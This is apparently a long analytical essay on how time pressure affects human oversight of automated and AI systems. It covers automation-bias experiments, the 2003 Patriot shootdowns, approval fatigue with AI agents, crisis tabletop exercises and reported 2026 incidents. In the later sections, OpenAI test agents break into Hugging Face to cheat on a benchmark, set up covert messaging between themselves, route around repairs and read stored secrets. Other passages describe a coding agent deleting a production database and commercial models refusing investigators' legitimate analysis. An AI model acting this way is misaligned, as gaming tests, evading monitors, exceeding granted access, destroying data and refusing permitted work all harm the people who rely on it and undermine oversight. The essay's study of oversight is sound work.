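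Some of the disagreement may depend on whether people see the advice before or after forming their own opinion. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares two earlier experiments in which hurried people tended to stick with whatever came first. In one, people saw an AI's prediction first, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. In the other, people made their own decision first, and those with more time were more willing to change it to match the AI.

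This pattern fits the pathologists, who saw the AI's estimate as they looked at each image. It fits the face-matching result less well, because those participants answered first and still relied more on advice when hurried. A 2-second look may have left them too unsure of their own answer to keep it.

Taking more time may also lead people to reject good advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision were more likely to rely on themselves, whether the AI was right or wrong. The study did not assign people to take longer, so harder decisions or more skeptical participants could explain the link. Higher stakes also seemed to make people more likely to accept wrong advice, so it is risky to assume that people will check a machine's advice carefully just because a decision is important.

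### Getting people to think before they agree

A common way to keep people from simply copying a machine's answer is to have them commit to their own before they see it. But Mastrianni and colleagues note that this can make people less willing to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. It can also slow them down. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), hurried people who saw the AI's advice first were about as accurate as those who saw it later, and faster.

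Mastrianni and colleagues tested advice that came late in a decision. Thirty-five clinicians who treat severe injuries listened to reports about simulated patients. The reports averaged 91 seconds, and the clinicians had 30 more seconds after each one to finish deciding whether the patient needed treatments such as a blood transfusion. For some patients, a display collected the information as it arrived. For others, the display also gave recommendations at the end of the report, and three-quarters of these recommendations were correct.

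Clinicians' odds of making a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with both the information and the recommendations as with no AI. Displaying the information without the recommendations made no clear difference.

But the recommendations can't account for the whole improvement. Clinicians who decided before a recommendation appeared were correct 64 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for decisions made at the same stage with the information display alone. The two displays were the same up to that point, so chance or easier cases probably explain part of the gain.

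In about a third of the decisions, clinicians had moved on to the next patient before the recommendation appeared. Those who saw a recommendation that contradicted their answer seldom switched, doing so in 15 of 66 cases when it was correct and 2 of 31 when it was wrong. Showing advice late is safer when people are already fairly accurate, and less useful when the machine is much more accurate than they are.

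Another approach is to show the advice only when it contradicts the person's answer. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people shown such advice kept their correct answer 84 percent of the time when the machine was wrong, but they also kept their wrong answer 41 percent of the time when it was right. Overall, they did no better than people who saw the advice from the start. The method might still save time in an emergency, because people would stop only for disagreements, but they would get no warning if they and the machine made the same mistake.

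Short pauses can help if they come at the right moment. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), making people pause over the advice when their trust in the AI was high reduced over-reliance and improved their decisions. When trust was low, the researchers showed a message for ten seconds saying that the AI was thinking. That delay did not make people more willing to accept good advice. Ten seconds would be a sixth of the time available to someone with one minute to decide.

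Explanations of the machine's advice are less promising. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that they made people rely more on predictions, but mostly on wrong ones, so people became no more accurate overall. The most persuasive explanations also made people much slower.

Showing the machine's level of confidence may work better, at least for trained people. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Saster tested pilots in a simulator with a system that advised them on ice building up on the aircraft. Pilots who could see the system's confidence change from moment to moment had fewer ice-related stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability, and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. But in a 2020 experiment on predicting incomes, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that showing people an AI's confidence made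 their trust better matched to its accuracy without improving their decisions. To benefit, people need a better option when the machine's confidence is low, and that confidence has to be accurate.

Shaw and Nave found that when people were paid for correct answers and given immediate feedback, they rejected 42 percent of wrong advice, up from 20 percent. They also accepted slightly more of the right advice. Real emergencies rarely provide such quick feedback, so the finding mainly supports practicing beforehand with a machine that sometimes makes mistakes.

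### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23 a battery near the Kuwaiti border hit a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. On April 2 a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the Patriot computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew sent a signal that should prompt a friendly aircraft to identify itself, but got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defense.

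The inquiry found several causes. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, covering weapons from around the world and not just those Iraq was likely to use. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery was also waiting for some of its communications equipment, so the crew had a limited picture of the air traffic around them.

The Patriot crew had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practiced recognizing general types of threat, but not false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the crew had delayed firing briefly, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

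Following the computer's wrong classification was an error of commission, although the crew did check it first. They looked for a friendly signal and found none. A check is useful only if its result depends on whether the machine is right, but here a missile and an aircraft with broken equipment would both have been silent.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It described the system as largely automatic and said operators had been trained to trust its software. This approach suited defense against a heavy missile attack, when people couldn't assess every target in time. But in Iraq the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

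With so many friendly flights, even rare mistakes matter. If the system misidentified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, 41,000 flights would produce about four false alarms. With nine real missiles, nearly a third of the alarms would be false. The true risk also depended on how many batteries tracked each aircraft and for how long. The board thought there could have been millions of these observations.

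The board recommended better identification, better sharing of information and more control for operators. Operators needed information that could show the computer was wrong as well as more control, because people had approved the decision that led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew. But waiting for that information can be dangerous, because operators who hesitate over a real missile may be killed.

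Military education may help people use advice more selectively. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy to identify a military target, showed them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The cadets matched their trust in the algorithm to its reliability better than similar members of the public did. But they were volunteers taking a survey for a little course credit, so the result is weak evidence of what a Patriot crew would do with a minute to decide.

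### Approving the actions of an AI agent

An AI agent may take many steps toward a goal, such as editing files and running programs, and ask a person to approve some of them. That person must judge each step and the whole plan, often while doing other work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to repeated requests. They also argue that agents produce information faster than people can meaningfully review it, and that using agents gradually weakens the skills needed to supervise them.

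Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and one of them is harmful. A supervisor who approves every request without reading it will be right 99.5 percent of the time. Unless the harmful action causes a visible problem, nothing will prompt the supervisor to change this habit.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 people who regularly used AI for programming, writing and other work. Participants checked the AI's output less when they were short of time, when a task seemed unimportant or when the AI had done well before. One said they thought less about the output when rushed, because finishing mattered more than quality. Another said that when very busy, they might not notice they had stopped thinking about it.

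Some participants chose not to check unimportant work, which can be sensible. Others realized they should have looked more closely only when something went wrong. A person could also stay active without thinking carefully, for example by repeatedly approving commands or telling an agent to fix an error while paying attention only to whether the final result seemed to work.

These are a small group's recollections of everyday tasks, so they can't show how much time pressure increases mistakes. But they suggest that a record of someone clicking "approve" is poor evidence that the person checked anything.

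The researchers then had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. Its code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that caused a visible failure, and sometimes had a defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily identified faulty code when the failure was visible, but they often missed the other defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others found evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

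Missing a silent defect is an error of omission, and telling people to be more careful may not prevent it, since these participants believed they had been careful. They needed a test that would distinguish working code from broken code, much as the Patriot crew needed a better way to distinguish a missile from an aircraft. Designing such a test can take longer than approving the action, so a team that expects to supervise agents under time pressure should prepare its tests in advance.

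Human approval may also offer less protection than it seems to. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. They propose judging oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An approval button for an agent that acts every second might fail that test even with an attentive supervisor. Automatic limits on what the agent can do, or a pause before any action that people can't undo, would give the supervisor time to make a real decision.

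## Decisions by command groups and cabinets

One supervisor can sometimes stop an AI agent. But if the agent has spread through a power company's computers, stopping it may mean cutting off electricity to a city, and the company, its regulator, the police and a government minister may all have a say. Each may be an expert, but none has all the information or all the authority.

### Why groups need a minimum time

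Before such a group can act, its members have to share what they know, settle who is in charge, reconcile their goals and coordinate their actions. These steps take time however quickly the members think. Suppose five officials join an emergency call. Getting everyone on the line takes 6 minutes, each official reports in turn for 2 minutes, and passing on the orders takes another 4. The whole process takes 20 minutes, even if all five know what to do as soon as they have heard the reports.

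The group also has to wait for its slowest member. If each of five officials independently has a 90 percent chance of joining within 6 minutes, the chance that all five join in that time is 59 percent (0.9⁵).

Teams can lose even more time waiting for one another to act. In a British exercise that simulated a nerve-agent attack, an attacker and more than 70 passengers were on a stopped train. Police were interviewing three other suspects about 150 miles away, and a search team had found a secret laboratory at a third site. Information uncovered at one site took an average of 31 minutes to reach another.

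Fire and ambulance crews had a rescue plan, but they couldn't enter the train until more than 90 minutes after they arrived, because the police had to arrest the attacker first. A more experienced fire commander would have had to wait just as long. The police didn't know whether the attacker was the fourth suspect their colleagues were looking for, or whether that man was still at large. After the arrest, it took less than half an hour to get the remaining passengers out.

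Real responses have broken down in similar ways. After the Manchester Arena bombing in 2017, it took more than two hours to send firefighters to the scene. *Multi-agency emergency response*, from CREST, a British center for security research, reports that the review of the attack found poor communication and difficulty working across agencies.

Distance also makes coordination harder. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) describes a NATO exercise in which some players were in Poland and others joined from their home countries. They had trouble synchronizing their responses across time zones. One observer said that ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other".

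### Agreeing too soon

A group can save time by deferring to its leader and not looking for more information. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued that individuals, groups and organizations under serious threat tend to take in less information and leave control to fewer people, usually higher up. Both changes push them toward the response they know best, a pattern Staw and colleagues called threat rigidity.

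In their account, a threat's effect on a group depends on where its members think it comes from. If they blame an outsider and expect to win, they pull together, back their leader and ignore unusual suggestions. If they blame the group's own failings or expect to lose, they are more likely to argue and turn against the leader. A ministry under foreign cyberattack might therefore unite behind its leader, while a company that had lost control of its own AI might split into factions.

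The psychologist Irving Janis had instead attributed premature agreement to groupthink, in which members of close-knit groups value agreement so much that they stop criticizing one another's ideas. But Staw and colleagues pointed out that all of his cases involved an external threat, which may have mattered more than the groups' closeness. They also cited an experiment in which making groups more cohesive did not worsen their decisions. If they are right, officials who have never met could agree too soon as easily as officials who know each other well.

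A familiar response is sometimes the right one. A crew at an ordinary house fire does well to follow its commander and use the usual method. Rigidity is dangerous when the situation has changed so much that the usual method no longer works, as at the fertilizer depot in West, Texas.

The theory is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Staw and colleagues reviewed existing research rather than collecting new data, and "threat" did not have the same meaning in all of the studies they used. More than four decades later, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues found in *Old Habits Die Hard* (2025) that researchers often cite the theory but have done little to develop it. DeBode and colleagues called for research on which threats cause rigidity and under what conditions. For now, the theory is more useful as a warning than as a way to predict what a particular group will do.

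Some training may help. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) recommends the principles of crew resource management, which airlines use to teach crews to share information and question a captain's mistakes.

### Deliberating too long

Other groups keep deliberating until it is too late. This failure to commit when every option looks bad and delay is itself harmful is called decision inertia. Nicola Power and Laurence Alison, in *Decision inertia in critical incidents*, distinguish it from avoiding a decision. People in this state know that the incident will get worse if they do nothing. Knowing this makes them think harder about what could go wrong, and they keep going over the same options even though no more useful information is coming.

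*Avoidant authority* calls the choices that cause this trouble "least-worst" because every option does some harm. Deciding whether to lock down a country in a pandemic is one example.

Suppose a commander has two rescue plans. One would lead to 20 deaths and the other to 22, but the commander can't tell which is which, and each minute of delay leads to another death. Tossing a coin would lead to 21 deaths on average, while thinking for three minutes and then choosing the better plan would lead to 23. The closer two bad options are, the harder it is to choose between them and the less the choice matters. If the plans would instead lead to 20 and 60 deaths, three minutes of thought would save 17 lives on average compared with tossing a coin.

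In *Decision inertia*, Alison, Power and colleagues (2015) studied how several agencies responded to a simulated plane crash. When a task had no deadline, lacked clear direction and involved more than one agency, teams tended to look for information within their own agency instead of working with the others. These conditions occurred together, so the exercise can't show how much the missing deadline contributed. *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, suggests that setting artificial deadlines or spelling out unstated ones might help.

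Fear of blame may also contribute. In a simulated police investigation that Waring and colleagues reported in 2013, officers who worried about having to answer for bad decisions performed worse and found it harder to tell relevant information from irrelevant. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which accountability led students to check a computer's advice more carefully. Those students could avoid mistakes by checking their gauges, but more checking won't turn up an option that is safe from criticism when every option does harm.

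Van den Heuvel, Alison and Power (2012), in *Coping with uncertainty*, used a hostage negotiation to show how a team of senior police officers could manage uncertainty by using different strategies at different stages of a decision.

Most of this research attributes delay to how individuals think, and *Group processes and interoperability* notes that studies of strategic decisions in emergencies have tended to neglect the group. In the train exercise, the firefighters had already decided and were waiting for the police, not struggling to choose between bad options, so training them to be more decisive wouldn't have helped.

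It can also be hard to tell whether a group deliberated too long or agreed too soon. Alison (2019), in *Making life-or-death decisions is very hard*, discusses the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London, where officials told residents to stay in their apartments for the first two hours. The officials may have been agonizing over whether to evacuate, which would be inertia. They could equally have been holding on to a familiar rule, since staying put was the standard advice for British tower blocks, which are supposed to contain a fire within one apartment.

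A deadline can stop a group from going in circles, but it can also rush a group that has agreed too soon into acting on its mistake. Before setting one, a leader could ask what information is still on its way, when it will arrive and whether it would change the decision. If nothing expected in time could change the decision, the group should act. If nobody can say what would show the plan to be wrong, the group may not have examined it closely enough.

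### When agencies want different things

Power and Alison put 13 teams, made up of 50 experienced commanders from the British police, fire and ambulance services, through a simulated gun attack at a train station. *Offence or Defence?* reports how long each team took to make two joint decisions that had no deadline.

The teams first had to agree how to divide the area into zones by level of danger, which determined who could enter. Later, with people bleeding to death on the station concourse, they had to decide whether to let in volunteers from the emergency services. The volunteers could save lives but had no specialist training or protective equipment for a gun attack. The researchers designed this decision to have no right answer, and each team got an angry message from a fire chief whatever it chose.

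When the commanders listed their main goals after the exercise, the police most often named finding or stopping the attackers, while the fire and ambulance services most often named saving lives and treating patients. Yet commanders generally disagreed with a statement that the agencies' goals were inconsistent, rating it 2.3 on average on a scale from 1 to 7.

Under British guidance, the three services should work together to "save life" and "reduce harm". Power and Alison argue that such broad goals can hide a conflict. A paramedic may take "save life" to mean reaching the wounded immediately, and a fire commander may take it to mean keeping crews away from the gunmen. Power and Alison suggest that each agency state specifically what it intends to do.

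The researchers also sorted the goals into "approach" goals, such as treating patients, and "avoid" goals, such as protecting emergency workers. They then classified each team by which kind most of its members had listed:

| Median time | Mostly approach goals | Mostly avoid goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreeing on the danger zones** | 11 minutes | 16 minutes |
| **Deciding on the volunteers** | 9.5 minutes | 2 minutes |
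| **Whole exercise** | 84 minutes | 71 minutes |

Teams with mostly avoid goals decided about the volunteers in 2 to 3 minutes, and four of the five kept them out. Teams with mostly approach goals took between 5 and 36 minutes and split three to four. Perhaps they found it harder because they wanted to help the wounded but could see how dangerous it would be.

The statistics make these differences look more certain than they are. The reported effect sizes imply about 47 observations, so the analysis seems to have counted each team's time once for every member, although teammates shared a single time. The difference over the volunteers is still hard to attribute to chance. With seven teams of one kind and five of the other, such a complete separation would happen by chance about once in 400 tries.

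It is less clear that the goals caused the difference. A team that had quickly decided to keep the volunteers out may have listed protecting emergency workers as a goal because of that decision. The teams were also much slower than the fire commanders Klein interviewed, who made most of their decisions in under a minute. The teams typically took more than ten minutes just to agree on the danger zones, though part of that gap may be due to a harder problem and the time it took to record the decision.

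### Exercises with AI emergencies

There is little research on how governments decide in emergencies. *Leading through Crisis*, a systematic review, found only nine studies of institutional decision-makers. Several organizations have asked officials to act out an AI emergency to find out how they might handle a real one.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND, an American research organization, ran in 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US government officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The players acted as senior members of the National Security Council, who had to recommend to the president how to respond.

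In the first half of the scenario, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computers worldwide. Each exercise lasted two hours, including briefings and a final review, so the players had less than an hour to discuss each half.

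The group stalled over who had attacked, because the answer determined what they wanted to do about China. If China was responsible, the group would treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to counter Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the group would want China in an international coalition. If it was a rogue AI, the group would need China's help quickly to lock down networks. They couldn't easily mobilize against China while asking for its help.

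Some actions made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. Starting with these is one way to avoid decision inertia, because the group can act before it settles the question dividing it. The players called them "no-regret" options, which is too generous because isolating a data center could also cut off a hospital that relies on it. The players themselves worried about the side effects of emergency measures.

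The players wanted faster ways to trace an attack and study the AI behind it. They also wanted to shut down particular systems without shutting down everything, which would require cooperation from the companies that own those systems. They asked for backup systems, secure communications, a private channel to China and a detailed response plan. In two of the exercises they discussed what to tell the public, but couldn't agree on whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous.

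The script partly explains why the attacker's identity mattered so much. The designers withheld it in the first half and revealed it after an imaginary week, but they could as easily have revealed it after an hour or never. An exercise can show which questions a government would need to answer, but not how much time a real government would have or need to answer them. The notetakers were also looking for capabilities and plans that the players seemed to need, so their long lists aren't surprising.

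*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 players, all senior officials, acted as cabinet members. They had two turns to respond to FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. They had to decide whether this was a national crisis and what to do about the model's developer, which their own government had funded. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards for anyone to download, so pressuring the first developer was no longer enough.

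The officials had not agreed on when a series of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They relied on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. They didn't know which essential services were most exposed, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. International negotiations were too slow to help.

They asked for thresholds agreed in advance, independent experts who could assess a model, regular reviews of national cyberdefenses, and international arrangements that could start quickly. They also thought specific advice to the organizations most at risk would be more useful than a broad public warning.

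Acting against the developer would have meant admitting a failure and damaging a company the state had backed. In an exercise, an official can recommend such action without losing a job or an election. Real ministers might hesitate longer, or the fear of being blamed for deaths might make them act sooner. The exercises can't show which is more likely, because the players' decisions couldn't hurt them or anyone else.

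Setting thresholds is probably the easiest of these requests to meet before a crisis. However, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI should trigger an emergency response. A threshold can also miss a serious incident. If a government agreed to convene whenever attackers disabled three hospitals in a day, an attack on its only payment system would not trigger a meeting. It would be safer to have several triggers and let officials call a meeting when none applies.

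The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation at a one-day workshop in Washington in April 2025. People attending a Johns Hopkins University symposium played US agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments, including China's. They had to respond in real time to ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. Later, they also saw signs of foreign interference and of a possible Chinese breakthrough to artificial general intelligence.

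The players struggled to verify the intelligence, contain the danger and decide what response would be proportionate and legal. One of them, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, and doubted that anyone could write one that covered them all.

A government can decide in advance who can give an order without predicting what will happen, though Huang is probably right about a detailed script. If the five officials on the emergency call had agreed that any three could order a shutdown, the chance of getting enough people on the line within 6 minutes would rise from 59 to 99 percent. If only three joined, their reports would take 6 minutes, compared with 10 for all five, but the two missing officials might be the ones who knew which hospitals would lose power.

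## Decisions in AI incidents and how much thought each allows

In July 2026, two companies had to respond to a real AI incident without a prepared plan. AI agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well an AI can exploit security flaws. The agents were looking for the test's answers so that they could cheat, which nobody at either company had intended.

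### The Hugging Face intrusion

Both companies later published accounts of what their staff knew and did. This sequence comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report, with all times in UTC:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| **Saturday, June 27** | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning. Staff traced it to the test and advised that it could continue |
| **Sunday, July 5** | After an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken over a shared software store, and took it offline |
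| **Tuesday, July 7** | OpenAI resumed its security tests |
| **Thursday, July 9, 02:28** | The agents took the first of the actions that Hugging Face later reconstructed |
| **Saturday, July 11, 04:38** | The agents first read internal data from a Hugging Face server |
| **Monday, July 13, 14:14** | The agents took their last recorded action, after Hugging Face had cut off their access |
| **Thursday, July 16** | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
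| **Sunday, July 19, 12:03** | A new alert warned OpenAI of unusual activity on its own systems |
| **Sunday, July 19, 17:37** | OpenAI began stopping the test |
| **Monday, July 20** | The two companies connected their investigations |

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* counts 17,613 actions over about four and a half days. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of them came on the Saturday, an average of one every 11 seconds, and 3,892 on the Sunday. About two-thirds of the actions therefore fell on a weekend. A person who spent ten seconds reading each action would have needed 49 hours to read them all.

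People still had time to stop the agents, since almost 58 hours passed between the agents' first look at Hugging Face's internal data and their last recorded action. WeLiveSecurity, a security news site, makes the same point about the whole affair, blaming it on people who failed to control the agents.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), software that uses a language model to sort security alerts flagged the break-in. Accounts of what went wrong next differ. noze writes that nothing connected the separate warning signs during the attack. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, writes that the software connected them but did not rate the alert as critical or page the staff on call. On either account, the alert was rated too low. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a severe alert reaches a responder within minutes on any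 day of the week.

That fix could save far more time than faster thinking. If an alert had reached someone an hour after the agents got in, and that person had taken another hour to decide and cut off access, the agents would have been inside for two hours instead of 58.

The delay did less damage than it could have. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agents' actions failed, and that they sent every destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud services in a mode that only simulates the result. But the agents also downloaded four private collections of code, and cutting off their access couldn't undo that.

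### Three weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had a chance to intervene two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. The people who investigated the June 27 alert correctly traced it to ExploitGym. They also saw that the agents were using the shared software store to leave each other messages and reach other machines. But the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

They had found the source of the activity but misjudged how much it mattered. The setting probably made that judgment harder, because some hacking is normal in a test of hacking ability. A scan that would alarm a bank's security team is a much weaker cue there. Horatau (2026), a security engineer, judges the incident more harshly in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calling it a major failure of security operations. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led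 to a faster response.

Stopping the test on June 27 might not have been enough. OpenAI stopped the agents on July 5, when it took the software store offline, canceled their passwords and closed the security hole they had used. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. On July 8, a day after the tests resumed, the agents set up a new way to exchange messages. Incident response leaders had not understood the significance of the earlier one, although the staff who handled the June alert had seen it. A pause gives people time to work out what is happening, but it helps little if they restart before they have done so.

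The alert on July 19 came just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Responders began stopping the test 5 hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's machines. OpenAI doesn't say how long its staff took to notice the alert, investigate it or decide what to do.

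OpenAI has since set time limits for some of these steps. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting worrying behavior, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

On June 27 the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a test that sets off a severe alert can continue only if staff can show that it is safe. But the agents keep running while people investigate, and at the pace of that Saturday in July, they could take about 320 actions in an hour. Under Germany's 30-minute rule for nuclear reactors, by contrast, automatic systems keep the plant safe while the operators think.

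OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but the company adjusted the monitoring after learning what to look for, and it gives no figure for false alarms. If a system pages people every night about harmless tests, they may start to dismiss its warnings.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did up to July 13. The description of how OpenAI's staff responded comes from the company itself.

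### Finding out who was responsible

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, it knew that AI agents had carried it out, but not which model they used or whose they were. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the attack had exposed any OpenAI data. OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a talk by OpenAI, dates this contact to July 16.)

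The answer came on July 20, almost by accident. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already canceled two because its attacker had stolen them. It had also found in its own records the address of OpenAI's software store and the outside account where the agents kept their files.

A week had passed since the agents' last recorded action. Neither company could have avoided that delay by thinking harder on its own, because each had only part of the evidence.

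Mistaken suspicions could have done a lot of harm that week. Schneier (2026) thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company (*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). The officials in RAND's Los Angeles exercise also stalled over who was responsible, but they learned the answer from the script, whereas in July the answer depended on one company asking another for help.

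### Late detection or slow choice

By September 9, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had also disclosed four serious incidents in which Claude broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

In October, Anthropic reported unintended actions by AI models on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In one case, in July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A whole day spent deciding what to do about the tip would have been a small part of that delay. Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal tests, which prevents such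 actions without anyone having to spot them.

Some damage happens too fast for better detection or quicker thinking to help. In April 2026, Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, reported that an AI coding agent had deleted the company's main database and backups in nine seconds. The agent needed only one command to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. PocketOS couldn't reverse the deletion on its own, but Railway later recovered the data.

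In that case, the time to decide had passed before anyone could have been alerted. Even if an alarm had sounded after one second, a person would have had eight seconds to read it, understand it, decide and cut off the agent, and the single command would already have been sent. The useful time for a human decision was before the command ran. A provider could also hold deleted data for 24 hours before erasing it, which would give people most of a day to decide.

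Slow deliberation didn't clearly allow the harm in any of these cases. Hugging Face's alert was rated too low, OpenAI's staff reached the wrong conclusion on June 27, and the false tip went unnoticed. July 19 may be an exception, since deliberation could have taken up some of the five and a half hours. Because the incidents are few and companies choose what to disclose, these cases don't establish how often slow decisions are to blame.

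### How engineers resolve outages

The closest field research on this kind of work concerns ordinary failures of internet services. In *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, a 2015 thesis at Lund University, John Allspaw examined how engineers dealt with an outage at the online marketplace Etsy during a busy shopping period. He identified four rules of thumb:

1. Look first for a recent change to the software that could explain the problem.
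2. If no change fits, widen the search to anything else that might be contributing.
3. To narrow the search again, start with the explanation that comes to mind most easily, because the symptoms resemble either a recent problem or an old one that was hard to diagnose.
4. Before making a repair, ask a colleague to check it, and rely on that more than on automated tests.

The third rule resembles the recognition-primed decision (RPD) model. But the engineers matched symptoms to familiar problems to find a cause, whereas Klein's fire commanders mostly knew what was burning and had to choose an action. The fourth rule saves time, since a full set of tests can take longer than the company can wait. It also adds a second person who may see a flaw, though not if both people have the same mistaken idea of the cause.

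Allspaw studied one team during a single outage at the company where he worked, so his findings can't show how well the rules work in general. AI agents, unlike a broken program, may look for a way around a repair. The agents at OpenAI found a new way to communicate soon after staff blocked the old one. Engineers used to outages may take the return of normal service as proof that they have solved the problem.

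The two kinds of incident can also look alike at first. Heavy use by agents crashed OpenAI's software store, which led OpenAI to discover on July 5 that the agents had taken it over. An engineer who applied the first rule and looked only for a faulty update could have restarted the store and missed the agents.

### Using AI to investigate

Hugging Face's staff used AI to analyze the record of the agents' actions. The AI reconstructed the sequence of events, listed the passwords and keys the agents had touched, and separated real damage from false trails. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

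The list of stolen keys was especially useful because responders can only cancel the keys they know about. The agents had disguised much of their data, and noze reports that a simple text search of the records found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators identified after working out the disguise. Responders who relied on the simple search would not have known to cancel the rest.

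Hugging Face's first attempt at this analysis failed because the commercial models it tried refused to examine the attack commands. Their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, which also kept the stolen passwords in-house. It advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident, since a team with 30 minutes to decide whether to pause an agent doesn't have time to search for a usable model.

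Speed is less helpful if the AI's explanation is wrong. Engineers who used AI to investigate outages in 2026 reported that it sometimes confused correlation with cause. Allspaw's first rule carries the same risk. If a company updates its software every 30 minutes, an unrelated failure has about a one in three chance of happening within 10 minutes after an update. When that happens, an AI that looks for recent changes will find a plausible but wrong cause.

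An engineer can check whether an update caused the errors by reversing it on one server out of 20. If the errors stop there and continue on the others, the update is probably the cause. This check takes a few minutes and carries little risk. Asking the AI for a fuller explanation might take as long and could make automation bias worse.

When time is short, AI is safest to use for tasks where a person can check the result quickly. They can look up, for example, whether a listed key still works, but may have no quick way to check a claim about why an agent behaved as it did.

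### Sorting the decisions

Skilled intuition needs valid cues and long practice with clear feedback. A responder also has to consider whether a mistake can be undone, how much harm a false alarm would cause and who has to agree. The table below rates eight decisions on these points. The ratings are judgments based on the incidents above and on research into other emergencies, and they would differ between organizations.

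| Decision | Valid cues | Practice with feedback | Reversible? | Cost of a false alarm | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Isolate a machine** | Often | Frequent | Usually | Low if other machines can do its work | One engineer |
| **Revoke a credential** | Strong if it has leaked | Frequent | Yes, by issuing a new one | Low to moderate | One engineer, sometimes the owner |
| **Pause a model** | Mixed | Little so far | Usually in a test, less so in a live service | Low in a test, high for a live service | The on-call team, or senior managers |
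| **Judge whether it is an accident or an attack** | Weak | Rare | Yes, until someone acts on it | High if it leads to retaliation | Investigators, later perhaps a court |
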